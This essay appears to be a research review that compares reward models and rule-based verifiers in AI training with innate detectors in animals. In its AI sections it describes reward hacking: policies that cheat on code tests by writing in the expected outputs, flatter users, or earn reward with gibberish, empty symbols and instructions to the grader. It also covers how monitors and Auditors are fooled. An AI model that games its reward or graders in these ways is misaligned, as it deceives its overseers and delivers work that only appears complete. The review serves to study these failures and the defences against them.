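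The law is about training examples, so it leaves open how a detector behaves when someone attacks new inputs. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law to such attacks. For arbitrary data, its general bound requires the steepness to grow at least in proportion to $n^{1/d}$, the same rate as in earlier work. When restricted to functions with small errors, the bound also depends on the size of the attack.

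The general bound is very weak when there are many inputs. For a million examples with 784 inputs each, $n^{1/d}$ is only about 1.02. With two inputs it is 1,000, because the examples lie very close together and a function that fits them all has to change sharply from one to the next. A detector with few inputs can therefore be smooth only if it doesn't fit every example.

These bounds all concern functions that fit many examples closely, and innate detectors can avoid them by not fitting so closely. A detector that always returned the same score would need only one parameter, and no attack could change its output, but it would be useless. Bubeck and Sellke note that training can avoid the law by stopping before the network starts fitting noise. A sweetness receptor can work without millions of parameters because it doesn't have to score every food correctly. The bounds are a problem for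 developers who want a small, smooth reward model that reproduces a large set of noisy human judgements.

### Larger reward models aren't reliably safer

If reward models mainly lacked capacity, larger ones should be harder to fool. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports attacks on three versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each attack edited an answer that people had rejected, step by step, until the reward model scored it above the preferred answer.

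Simple edits, such as swapping letters and deleting words, succeeded 86% of the time against the smallest version, 57% against the middle one and 84% against the largest. The middle version also did best against two kinds of word replacement. When the researchers instead inserted an unrelated sentence into a good answer, its score rose 2.0% of the time with the largest version and about 0.5% of the time with the others.

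A test without any search gave similarly mixed results. In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,203 pairs of answers, one good and one flawed. Most of the pairs concern law and policy. For these, lawyers helped write the good answers, and a language model rewrote each one at about the same length with a single flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. A reward model passes on a pair if it scores the good answer higher, so guessing would pass half the time.

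On the test portion, eight reward models with 0.6 billion to 20 billion parameters passed between 68% and 84% of the time. The largest passed 80% of the time, compared with 70% for a 1.8-billion-parameter model from the same family, but unrelated models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters passed 83% and 84% of the time. All eight models had weak spots. When the flaw was a missing caveat, one 3-billion-parameter model chose the good answer 21% of the time, far worse than guessing.

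Training seems to matter more than size in these comparisons. AI judges fit this pattern too. Zhao and colleagues' repaired judge worked well with 7 billion parameters, and almost nothing fooled xVerify, another small judge.

### Making a reward model respond to less

Liu and colleagues also tried to repair their eight models by making them ignore part of what they had learned. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final hidden state $h$, and the repair changes only the weights $w$, as follows:

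1. Find pairs where the model scored the flawed answer higher.
2. Subtract the good answer's $h$ from the flawed answer's $h$, and average the differences for each type of flaw. This gives a direction that the model mistakes for quality.
3. Do this for the three or four types of flaw that the model handles worst.
4. Remove the part of $w$ that points along these directions, so that moving along them no longer raises the score. In practice the researchers subtracted somewhat more than this.

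For the types of flaw they targeted, the average pass rate rose from 62% to 86%. Retraining the models on similar examples raised it only to about 70%. (These averages come from the reported results for each model. The paper's own summary gives a slightly smaller gain of 21.1 points.)

This is probably the best evidence for premise 3 among these experiments, since the model got better when its score depended on less. But the original network is as large as before, and the researchers needed examples of each flaw to know what to remove. After the repair, three of the eight models lost up to 1.9 points on the types of flaw the researchers hadn't targeted, and two models lost almost 5 points on answers whose polished style hides an error.

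The repaired models were also tested only on fixed sets of answers. Removing three or four directions leaves thousands of others, and a policy in training could search among them for ones that raise the score.

### Training on successful attacks

The more common approach is adversarial training, which the image researchers also used. For a reward model, this means adding successful attacks to the training data, labeled as bad answers. It is difficult to confirm that high-scoring answers are bad without asking people to read thousands of them.

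*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) solved this with a second reward model. Its method, Adv-RM, trains a language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and the second model scores very low. Zhang and colleagues point out that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar text, so a large disagreement suggests that one of them is wrong. Adv-RM also requires the target to score the attack above an average ordinary answer. Without this requirement, the attack never succeeded in a test where the researchers knew the true reward.

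Human judges agreed that attacks on three leading reward models, with 27 billion, 70 billion and 340 billion parameters, had succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively. The 27-billion model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion model rewarded answers without punctuation.

To test the defence, the researchers trained smaller reward models with 8 billion parameters. They added about 1,000 attacks to the training data, each paired with a good ordinary answer, and trained the model again from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

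Policies trained with the hardened reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. Hardening didn't make the reward model worse at judging normal answers, and its RewardBench score rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. But the process took three times as much compute as ordinary training, and adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the resulting policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar.

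The attack failed after two rounds, but the hardened model may still have had exploits. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find a bad answer that both reward models score highly. Two models trained on the same human judgements may well share some mistakes, such as overrating flattery.

### Hardening against several attacks at once

Tamber and colleagues found that training a model against one kind of attack often didn't protect it from others. For example, training on edited words gave little or no protection against inserted sentences. So they trained a model with four kinds of adversarial training combined and compared it with an otherwise similar reward model of 3 billion parameters. For the three editing attacks, they tried 256 versions of an answer at each step, for up to 512 steps. The table shows how often each attack succeeded and the average number of steps,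 counting failures as 512.

| Attack | Success before | Success after | Steps before | Steps after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Simple edits to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted unrelated sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% | – | – |

The hardened model was clearly harder to fool, but most of the editing attacks still succeeded. It was weakest against plausible swaps, which leave the text more readable than the other edits do and don't require access to the model's parameters. Stronger training against only gradient-guided swaps reduced the success rate of those swaps to 42%, but plausible swaps still worked 90% of the time.

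How robust a hardened model appears also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Tamber and colleagues showed this with a retriever, a model that scores how relevant a passage is to a search query. After the retriever had been strongly trained against simple edits, an attack that tried up to about 8,000 versions of each text succeeded 9% of the time, while one that tried up to 131,000 succeeded 78% of the time.

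Even partial hardening helped in training. The researchers trained policies with hardened and ordinary reward models of 8 billion parameters. The policies trained with hardened models drifted less from their starting point, and an AI judge preferred their answers slightly more often. With moderate hardening, the judge preferred the hardened model's policy in 46% of comparisons and the ordinary model's policy in 40% to 43%, depending on the training settings.

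### Adding a second detector

Developers can add another detector to check the reward model instead of repairing it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) left the reward model unchanged and trained two other networks against each other. The Hacker writes answers that the reward model scores highly, and the Auditor learns to tell these from genuinely good answers. The Hacker gets a higher reward if it escapes detection.

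The Auditor separates exploits from good answers much better than the reward model's score does, because it uses the model's final hidden state instead. The researchers collected 500 good answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model's scores barely distinguished them, averaging 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits. The Auditor gave the good answers an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine, compared with 0.21 for the exploits. The hidden state contained the information needed to distinguish them, but the final step that produces a single score discarded it.

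The researchers then trained a new policy, multiplying each reward by the Auditor's probability raised to a power, usually 2. With a power of 2, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps about 79% of its reward, and one with 0.21 keeps about 4%. The table compares this method with others for a policy of 8 billion parameters. The first column shows how often the policy gave in when a user disagreed with a correct answer. The last column shows how often it cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test results into its code.

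| Training method | Gave in to user | Average length (tokens) | Cheated on code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model hardened with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model plus Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

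The Auditor reduced all three problems the most without making the policy less capable. The policy solved 38.4% of the programming tasks at the first attempt, slightly more than the 37.1% it solved with the original reward model. But it still cheated almost five times as often as before reinforcement learning.

These results count against the idea that a detector should use as little information as possible. The Auditor did better than the score because it had more information, whereas the repair made reward models ignore parts of their hidden state. Both methods helped, and both needed examples of successful exploits to identify which parts of the hidden state mattered.

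An Auditor trained on one kind of exploit doesn't necessarily detect another. One trained on excessive length detected flattery fairly well, but Auditors did little better than chance when transferring between code and either of the other tasks.

Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every answer during training. But they froze the Auditor before training the policy, so a long enough search might get around it too. They expect it to resist because it had already been exposed to a Hacker's attempts to evade it. The Hacker had to stay close to ordinary language, though, so those attempts didn't include the kind of gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found.

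## How are innate detectors fooled, and what limits the damage?

Many plants and animals benefit from triggering another species' innate detectors, and have had millions of years to evolve ways to do it. A detector that uses very little information is easy to exploit if something in its environment can produce the right signal. When the losses stay small, it is often because of something outside the detector, such as a second sensor or the rarity of the exploiter.

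### One chick that sounds like a brood

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of smaller birds, such as reed warblers. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) reviews the experiments on how the cuckoo fools these hosts. A few hours after hatching, the cuckoo chick pushes the host's eggs and chicks out of the nest. The hosts then feed it for about 20 days in the nest and two more weeks after it leaves, while it grows to six times their weight.

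A lone cuckoo chick gets about as much food as a whole brood of reed warblers. In 1998 Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble tested whether its size was the reason. They replaced reed warbler broods with a single blackbird or song thrush chick that weighed as much as a cuckoo chick, and the parents brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo. When the researchers added a loudspeaker that played a cuckoo's begging calls, the parents fed the blackbird or thrush as much as a cuckoo. A recording of a reed warbler brood had the same effect.

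Parents seem to respond to how fast the calls come. A single reed warbler chick calls about 0.3 times a second and a blackbird or thrush chick about once. A whole brood of reed warblers makes about 3.6 calls a second, and a cuckoo chick about 5.6. In a check on the loudspeaker itself, parents of ordinary reed warbler broods brought more food when recordings of a cuckoo or an extra brood were played beside their chicks, but not when the recording was of one extra reed warbler chick.

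A parent that relied on call rate alone would have a blind spot, because it couldn't distinguish one fast caller from several slow ones. But parents can also see one open mouth instead of four, and *Signals of need in parent-offspring communication* (Kilner, Noble and Davies, 1999) found that they use both what they see and what they hear. Davies suggests that the cuckoo's calls make up for its single mouth. For the parent as a whole, the cuckoo is therefore closer to an adversarial input than to a blind spot, because the parent's senses register the difference between one cuckoo and a brood but its feeding response doesn't correct for it.

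An exaggerated feature helps an exploiter only if the detector responds to it. Noble, Davies and colleagues (1999), in *The red gape of the nestling cuckoo*, tested whether the cuckoo chick's bright red mouth, which had looked like a second trick, brings it more food. They reddened the mouths of nestling robins, dunnocks and reed warblers. Parents gave these nestlings no more food than the others in the same nest, and reddening the mouths of a whole reed warbler brood made no difference either.

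These experiments measured how much food the parents brought, so they are evidence about an innate feeding response but don't show whether feeding a chick is rewarding.

The cuckoo also doesn't take as much as it could. Reed warblers will work harder for a while if researchers enlarge their brood, yet a cuckoo chick gets only about as much food as a normal brood. Davies suggests that a chick gains little by driving its hosts to a pace they can't keep up, since it depends on them for weeks. This protects the parents from exhaustion, but they still lose all of their own young, which is their main loss.

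### Flowers that smell like females

Some orchids attract male insects by imitating the scent of a female. The male tries to mate with the flower and carries its pollen to the next one. In *Sex pheromone mimicry in the early spider orchid (Ophrys sphegodes)*, Schiestl, Ayasse and Paulus (2000) offered male bees synthetic scents to find out which chemicals cause this behaviour. Blends of alkenes, one kind of hydrocarbon, made the males approach and pounce more often. Alkanes, a similar kind, attracted no more males than an odourless dummy, but the two together worked best. The researchers concluded that this mixture is both the female bee's sex pheromone and the scent that makes males try to mate with the orchid.

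If the flower and the female give off the same mixture, the detector has a blind spot. The detector drives courtship, an innate response, but the tests didn't show whether the males found it rewarding.

Some of these detectors are extremely selective. According to *Tissue-Specific Floral Transcriptome Analysis of the Sexually Deceptive Orchid Chiloglottis trapeziformis*, one relative of the early spider orchid attracts its wasp only with an unusual blend of acids, which must contain mirror-image molecules in the right proportions. A random mixture of chemicals would almost never set off such a detector. But plants that happened to smell slightly more like a female wasp would have attracted more pollinators and left more seeds, so natural selection could improve the scent a little at a time. Zhang and colleagues' search for high-scoring gibberish worked in much the same way.

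Sexual deception is also common. Several hundred plant species use it, in more than 22 genera and three families.

A male wasp that was harder to fool might do worse. *Pyrazines Attract Catocheilus Thynnine Wasps* describes the wasps that pollinate Australia's hammer orchids. The females live mostly underground and come up only to mate, when they perch on a low plant and release a scent. Patrolling males find them quickly, and the successful male carries the female off in flight. A male that stopped to check that a female was real would probably lose her to a faster one, while being fooled by a flower wastes only a little of his time.

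The early spider orchid's flowers don't fool many males. *Evolution of reproductive strategies in the sexually deceptive orchid Ophrys sphegodes* (2000) reports that pollinators rarely visit them.

### Chillies and the heat sensor

Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, opens the heat-sensing channel TRPV1. This exploit produces a false punishment instead of a false reward, and it benefits the plant by keeping away animals that destroy its seeds. In 2001 Joshua Tewksbury and Gary Nabhan found that packrats and cactus mice avoided chillies, while birds called curve-billed thrashers ate them. The researchers then fed both groups fruit from a mild chilli plant. Seeds that had passed through the birds germinated normally, but none of those eaten by the rodents did.

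TRPV1 opens in response to both heat and capsaicin, so its opening alone can't distinguish them. The nervous system as a whole may have enough information to do so, since heat also opens other channels that capsaicin doesn't affect. But people who know that a chilli isn't burning them still feel a burning sensation.

A change to the receptor can remove a simple detector's false trigger and keep its useful response, without an additional sensor. In 2002 Sven-Eric Jordt and David Julius found that the chicken version of TRPV1 responds to heat but hardly at all to the capsaicin in chillies. Mammals may never have faced much selection pressure for the same change, because a mammal that avoids chillies misses only a meal.

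### A second sensor for sugar

Calorie-free sweeteners exploit a detector that certainly drives reward. They activate the same taste receptor as sugar, so the tongue can't detect whether a sweet drink contains calories. If taste were the only source of reward, an animal would have no reason to prefer sugar to an equally sweet drink without calories.

In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference* (2020), Tan, Sisti and colleagues gave mice a choice between glucose and the sweetener acesulfame K, at concentrations the mice initially found equally attractive. Within 24 hours the mice had begun to prefer the glucose, and by 48 hours they drank almost only that. Mice that couldn't taste sweetness made the same switch, so the information had to come from somewhere other than the tongue.

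The signal that distinguishes glucose from artificial sweetener comes from the gut. Researchers found a group of brainstem neurons that responded to glucose but not to the sweetener, even when they delivered the glucose directly to the intestine. These responses disappeared when they cut the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brain. The gut's sensor depends on SGLT1, the protein that carries glucose into intestinal cells, and a drug that blocks SGLT1 greatly weakened the nerve's response.

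The researchers then used a toxin to stop the brainstem neurons from passing on their signals. The mice still preferred either sweet drink to water, so they could taste sweetness. But without the second sensor, they never came to prefer glucose to the sweetener acesulfame K, and drank as much of one as the other.

Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, traced the signal to neuropod cells, which sit in the lining of the intestine and connect directly with the vagus nerve. They bred mice whose neuropod cells stopped signalling under green light, and put a flexible optical fibre into each mouse's gut to deliver the light. The mice had already learned to prefer sucrose (table sugar) to the sweetener sucralose. When the light came on, they lost most of that preference within an hour, and it returned in later tests without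 the light.

Neuropod cells signal the presence of sugar by releasing glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to communicate. Blocking glutamate in the intestine also removed the preference. *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* reports that destroying a group of neurons in the hypothalamus removed it too. The table shows how strongly the mice in these experiments preferred sucrose to sucralose, where 50% means no preference.

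| What the researchers disabled | Preference for sucrose, controls | Preference for sucrose, disabled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neuropod cells | 90.8% | 58.9% |
| Glutamate signals in the intestine | 82.4% | 44.0% |
| Hypothalamic neurons | 77.1% and 82.0% (two groups) | 39.9% |

The groups were small (eight mice in the first experiment and four in the second), but different methods gave similar results. There is also evidence that the gut signal reaches the dopamine system. *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* (Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues, 2025) found that glucose in a mouse's intestine activated the frontal cortex through the vagus nerve and dopamine.

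However, the vagus nerve may not be the only route. *Learning of food preferences*, a review, lists several studies in which animals still learned to prefer flavours paired with glucose after surgeons cut the nerve's branches below the diaphragm. Most of this evidence also comes from mice, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* cautions that it doesn't establish how children choose food.

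### The gut sensor can be fooled too

The gut sensor protects the mouse because it is in the intestine rather than on the tongue. To activate it, a substance has to reach the intestine and enter SGLT1, as glucose must before the body can use it. Tan and colleagues point out that the signal therefore arrives only once the sugar is where the body can absorb it.

But the sensor is still narrow, and it detects a molecule rather than calories. Tan and colleagues repeated the choice test with MDG, a modified glucose that SGLT1 carries but the body can't use for energy. Mice came to prefer it to acesulfame K, as they had with glucose. MDG therefore exploits another blind spot in the gut sensor, because SGLT1 handles it like glucose. The sensor also misses some real food. Fructose has calories, but SGLT1 doesn't carry it, and mice don't learn to prefer it in this way.

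Activating the pathway directly can also fool the detector. Tan and colleagues gave mice two artificially sweetened drinks, one cherry-flavoured and one grape-flavoured, and made one sweeter than the other. On average, the mice chose the less sweet drink 18% of the time. The researchers had altered the mice's sugar-responsive brainstem neurons so that the drug clozapine would activate them. When they added clozapine to the less sweet drink, the mice came to choose it 61% of the time. Unaltered mice went only from 19% to 21% in the same test, so the drug itself wasn't the attraction.

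Adding a second sensor made the exploit harder to find, because a sweetener has to activate two unrelated proteins instead of one, but it didn't rule the exploit out. Tan and colleagues suggest developing a sweetener that activates both proteins, to reduce people's craving for sugar.

The protection is also slow, and it depends on having an alternative. An inexperienced mouse needs hours of drinking both sugar and sweetener to learn which is better. If the only other drink is water, it chooses the sweetener. The gut sensor makes sugar more rewarding, but doesn't cancel the reward from the sweetener's taste. This is more like adding a term to the total reward than multiplying the reward by an Auditor's output, which is the method Beigi and colleagues used.

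The intestine has signals that reduce eating. Buchanan and colleagues put a fat solution into the stomachs of five mice, which then ate less of their ordinary food. When the researchers silenced the neuropod cells, the fat no longer had this effect. This kind of satiety limits how much an animal will take from a single source of reward, even a misleading one. A calorie-free sweetener may partly escape this limit because it gives the gut little to detect. But an animal that gets no energy from its drink stays hungry, so it has a reason to keep looking for food.

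A learned reward model normally has neither protection. No later step in training checks whether the answer was useful and corrects the score, and the reward model gives the thousandth flattering answer as high a score as the first.

### When it pays to reject an egg

Cuckoo hosts can also defend themselves before the chick hatches. Reed warblers learn what their own eggs look like and sometimes throw out one that looks different. Cuckoos that specialise in reed warblers have evolved eggs that look like the warblers' eggs, so the warblers sometimes throw out one of their own by mistake.

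Davies and two colleagues calculated when rejecting an egg is worth the risk. A normal clutch has four eggs, and the cuckoo removes one before laying its own. If the parents accept the cuckoo's egg, they lose all their own eggs. If they try to reject it, they choose the wrong egg 30% of the time and still lose all their own. The other 70% of the time, they remove the cuckoo's egg but break an average of half an egg of their own, leaving 2.5. The calculation also assumes that a parent that tries to reject an egg when there is no cuckoo egg in the nest makes a mistake 30% of the time, losing 1.2 eggs. The table shows the average number of the parents' own eggs that survive.

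| Parents' policy | No cuckoo egg | Cuckoo egg present |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accept every egg | 4 | 0 |
| Reject the egg that looks wrong | 3.64 | 1.75 |

Let $p$ be the share of nests with a cuckoo egg. Rejecting is better when the expected gain from parasitised nests, $1.75p$, exceeds the expected loss from the others, $0.36(1-p)$, which happens when $p$ is above about 17%. (Davies rounds 3.64 to 3.6, which gives 19%.) Across Britain, cuckoos parasitise only about 6% of reed warbler nests, so a warbler with no other information does better to accept an egg that looks nearly right. When the researchers put model eggs resembling the warblers' own into nests, the warblers accepted 97% of them.

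Warblers do better still when they see a cuckoo at the nest. When the researchers also put a stuffed cuckoo there, the warblers rejected 56% of these eggs. They seem to adjust to the local risk over longer periods too. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, the share of parasitised nests fell from 22% in 1985 to between 2% and 6% in 1995–97. Over the same period, the share of nests where warblers rejected a clearly foreign-looking model egg fell from 75% to 25%. Davies considers this drop too fast for genetic change, so individual birds were probably adjusting their behaviour.

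Cuckoos have evolved responses to these defences. Besides laying eggs that match the hosts' own, they lay in the afternoon, when the hosts are more likely to be away, and spend less than ten seconds at the nest. Both habits help keep the hosts from seeing a cuckoo at the nest, which is the clue that a stuffed cuckoo provides.

Other hosts have no such defence. The dunnock, a small bird, accepts cuckoo eggs that look nothing like its own blue ones. One explanation is that dunnocks haven't had time to evolve a defence. Hosts of the brown-headed cowbird, a North American parasite that has spread as people cleared forests, provide good evidence for this explanation. Species that have lived alongside cowbirds for a long time reject foreign eggs more often than species that met them recently. Evolution can therefore repair an innate detector, but a new exploit may work for a very long time first.

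### The danger of learning from one example

Reed warblers can tell a cuckoo's egg from their own, yet they feed a cuckoo chick that looks nothing like theirs. In *Learning to recognize nestlings is maladaptive for cuckoo Cuculus canorus hosts* (1993), Arnon Lotem argues that learning to recognise chicks would do the warblers more harm than good.

Suppose a bird learns what its chicks look like from its first brood, then rejects any chick that looks different. If a cuckoo parasitises that first brood, the cuckoo is the only chick left in the nest, so the parent would learn that its young look like cuckoos and would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life.

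A simplified version of the argument shows why this risk is so hard to outweigh. Let $q$ be the chance that a cuckoo parasitises any given brood, and compare the first brood with a later one:

- The chance of a cuckoo first and the bird's own chicks later is $q(1-q)$. The learner then throws away a healthy brood, worth $B$.
- The chance of its own chicks first and a cuckoo later is $(1-q)q$. The learner then rejects the cuckoo and gains $b$, the value of the time and effort saved.

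The two chances are equal, whatever the value of $q$. In the other two cases learning makes no difference. So learning helps only if $b$ is greater than $B$, that is, if getting rid of a cuckoo chick is worth more than a healthy brood. That is very unlikely, because the cuckoo has already destroyed the parents' own eggs. At best the parents save some effort and have time to try again.

Eggs are different because the parents' own eggs remain in the nest beside the cuckoo's. A bird that learns from a parasitised clutch will accept both kinds in future, which is a much smaller mistake than rejecting its own. The same applies to parasites that grow up alongside the host's chicks. As Lotem's argument predicts, these parasites are more likely to look like the host's young, presumably because their hosts reject strange chicks.

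American coots show that learned recognition can work when the examples are reliable. Coots often lay eggs in each other's nests. Shizuka and Lyon (2010), in *Coots Use Hatch Order to Learn to Recognize and Reject Conspecific*, found that parents learn from the first chicks to hatch, which are normally their own, and reject later ones that look different. When the researchers swapped in another pair's chicks at the start of hatching, some parents rejected their own, which is the mistake Lotem's argument depends on.

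A cuckoo host couldn't safely use the coots' method, because cuckoos usually hatch before the host's own chicks. Coots also seem to learn again each year, according to UC Santa Cruz, so a bad first season need not affect later ones.

Unlike Lotem, the biologist Tomáš Grim argues that most hosts don't recognise strange chicks simply because parasites are too rare for the ability to evolve. He and his colleagues reported in 2003 that reed warblers deserted about 15% of cuckoo chicks. The parents may be able to do this without recognising the chick, for example by giving up on any brood that needs feeding for much longer than usual. Such a rule would limit their losses without requiring them to learn anything they could get wrong.

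The simple rule "feed whatever is in the nest" therefore gives parents no way to reject a cuckoo chick, but it can't make them lose a brood that no cuckoo has visited. The learned detector would have more information but could do more damage, because one misleading example could affect every later decision.

Young geese learn from a single example. Soon after hatching, a gosling imprints on a conspicuous object, usually its mother, and follows it from then on. If the mother isn't there, it may imprint on a boot or a box. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes sketches how this might work. A crude innate detector responds to anything roughly like a parent, and its signal trains a second, learned detector to recognise that particular object. The learned detector then produces a reward whenever the gosling is near the object. Byrnes says he hasn't read enough of the research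 to know whether this is right.

There is separate evidence that such objects are rewarding. In 1969 Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese found that newly hatched chicks and ducklings learned to press a pedal that turned on a flashing light.

A box looks nothing like a goose, so a gosling that imprints on a box has enough visual information to tell the two apart. Its innate detector processes that information wrongly, as happens with an adversarial input, except that nobody had to search for the box. The learned detector then reproduces the mistake very accurately.

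Timing normally prevents this. Byrnes puts the sensitive period at 13 to 16 hours after hatching, when the mother is almost certain to be the most conspicuous thing nearby. After that the learned detector stops changing, so no impostor can replace her. This gives an exploiter only a few hours to act, but it also makes any mistake permanent.

### Sympathy for teddy bears

In Byrnes's account, sympathy is a source of reward because it makes a friend's happiness pleasant and a friend's suffering unpleasant. *Social drives 1* describes how sympathy can fail in both directions.

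A false positive is concern for something that doesn't warrant it. Byrnes's "silly example" is trying to improve the welfare of teddy bears. Another of his examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the chatbot LaMDA. A teddy bear's owner knows that it feels nothing, but this knowledge doesn't stop the owner's concern.

Teddy bears may even be the product of a search. In 1985 Robert Hinde and L. A. Barden measured bears made since the early 1900s and found that their foreheads had grown and their snouts had shrunk, making them look more like babies. Manufacturers could have carried out this search without planning to, just by continuing to make the designs that sold.

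False negatives are more serious because people have a reason to cause them. If a friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, a person can end this punishment by helping. They can also end it while the friend still suffers, by looking away and thinking about something else, by coming to see the friend as an enemy, as unimportant or as not quite a person, or by deciding that the friend is really doing fine.

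The learner here exploits its own reward function by looking away, deliberately creating a blind spot. Closing its eyes isn't enough, because thinking about the friend can also be unpleasant.

The limits that work for sugar don't help much when someone looks away from a friend in pain. The person who looks away has nothing like a gut sensor to detect later that the friend is still in pain, and the harm falls on someone else. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people don't always look away. He suggests that other drives stop them. Worry can force attention back to the problem, and love gives people a separate reason to stay involved. People also enjoy imagining that others admire them for being compassionate, which makes helping rewarding.

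These explanations are mostly untested. When a reader proposed some experiments, Byrnes replied that he could easily explain the results whichever way they came out.

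## Do rule-based rewards hold up better than learned ones in AI training?

Rule-based verifiers are the nearest thing in AI training to a narrow innate detector. Researchers can train the same policy twice, changing only the source of reward, and compare what it exploits each time. Comparing a hungry mouse with a language model can't isolate the effect of a simple detector, because the two differ in so many other ways.

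### DeepSeek's reasons for using rules

The best-known argument for rules comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using rules wherever possible because they are "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model, R1-Zero, that learned to reason from rule-based rewards alone. It earned one reward for a correct final answer or a program that passed a set of tests, and another of equal weight for putting its reasoning between the required tags.

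DeepSeek said it didn't use learned neural reward models on reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning". It added that retraining them would take a lot of computing power and complicate training.

In each of its 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Its accuracy on AIME, a high-school math competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If it had found an easier way to earn the reward than solving the problems, its accuracy on new problems would probably not have risen so far.

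R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. The rules didn't check for either problem, so neither lowered the model's reward. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent but made the model slightly worse at programming.

DeepSeek reported reward hacking in training on general requests. No rule can check whether an answer to such a request is helpful, so DeepSeek trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. As the policy trained against this model, its reward rose but its results on the competitive programming site Codeforces got worse. DeepSeek used rewards from such models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage.

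In this example, the reward model's training data contained no reasoning questions, so the policy may have lost some of its programming skill because the reward ignored that skill. A rule could also ignore a skill. The example doesn't show that the reward model gave high scores to bad answers.

DeepSeek still uses rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). For other tasks, it has replaced reward models that output only a number with the policy itself, a very large model that judges answers against written criteria. DeepSeek trains the policy to judge as well as to answer, and calls the resulting scores highly robust.

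### Correct answers that rules reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of three widely used rule-based verifiers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. They used GPT-4o's labels as the standard for correctness, and these labels agreed closely with those of human graders.

The verifiers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer, but they also rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% in the worst case. Most rules have trouble with answers in an unexpected form. For example, a verifier may not recognise that 0.5π equals 90°, or that "3 hours" equals "180 minutes".

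The problem was worse for stronger models, which solve harder questions with more complicated answers. It was also worse outside mathematics. On a set of general science questions, one verifier accepted only 47% of the correct answers.

When a verifier rejects a correct answer, the policy misses a reward but gains nothing to exploit. At most, the policy learns to write its answers in the form the verifier accepts, which is harmless. However, it learns less from the problems it solves.

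To recover some of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, Huang and colleagues used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to regrade only the rejected answers. This hybrid accepted about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and more than 98% of the answers it accepted were correct. On the hardest dataset, model-based grading raised the share of correct answers accepted from 84% to 92%.

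The improvement carried over to training. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests when trained with the hybrid, and 55.0% when trained with rules alone. Training longer with the rules didn't close the gap.

### A more accurate grader that failed in training

Huang and colleagues then trained the second grader on labelled examples. After training, it accepted 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%. Of all the answers it accepted, 73% were correct, up from 68%.

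In reinforcement learning, this more accurate grader did worse. After about 450 iterations, the policy's reward suddenly rose while GPT-4o's assessment of the same answers fell steeply. The policy had learned to respond with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. The policy's best average on the six tests was 55.6%, barely better than with rules alone, and its accuracy later collapsed.

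*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that an accuracy test can miss this kind of failure because nobody has optimised the test answers against the verifier.

The rules didn't protect the hybrid because it rewarded any answer that either grader accepted. A rule that compares answers will reject a lone brace, but the policy still earned the reward if the language model accepted it. Requiring both graders to accept an answer would have blocked this exploit, but it would also have rejected every correct answer that the rules reject.

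The study also tested 13 kinds of fake answer on 471 problems. For four of these kinds, the table shows the percentage that each of several graders accepted. The first kind is a sentence saying that the answer is correct, and the last contains instructions to the grader.

| Grader | Claim of correctness | Empty symbols | Gibberish | Instructions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Second grader before extra training (1.5B) | 21.7 | 23.6 | 20.8 | 5.3 |
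| Second grader after extra training (1.5B) | 35.0 | 29.5 | 10.6 | 16.1 |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | 22.1 | 5.9 | 18.1 | 3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 4.5 | 18.9 | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
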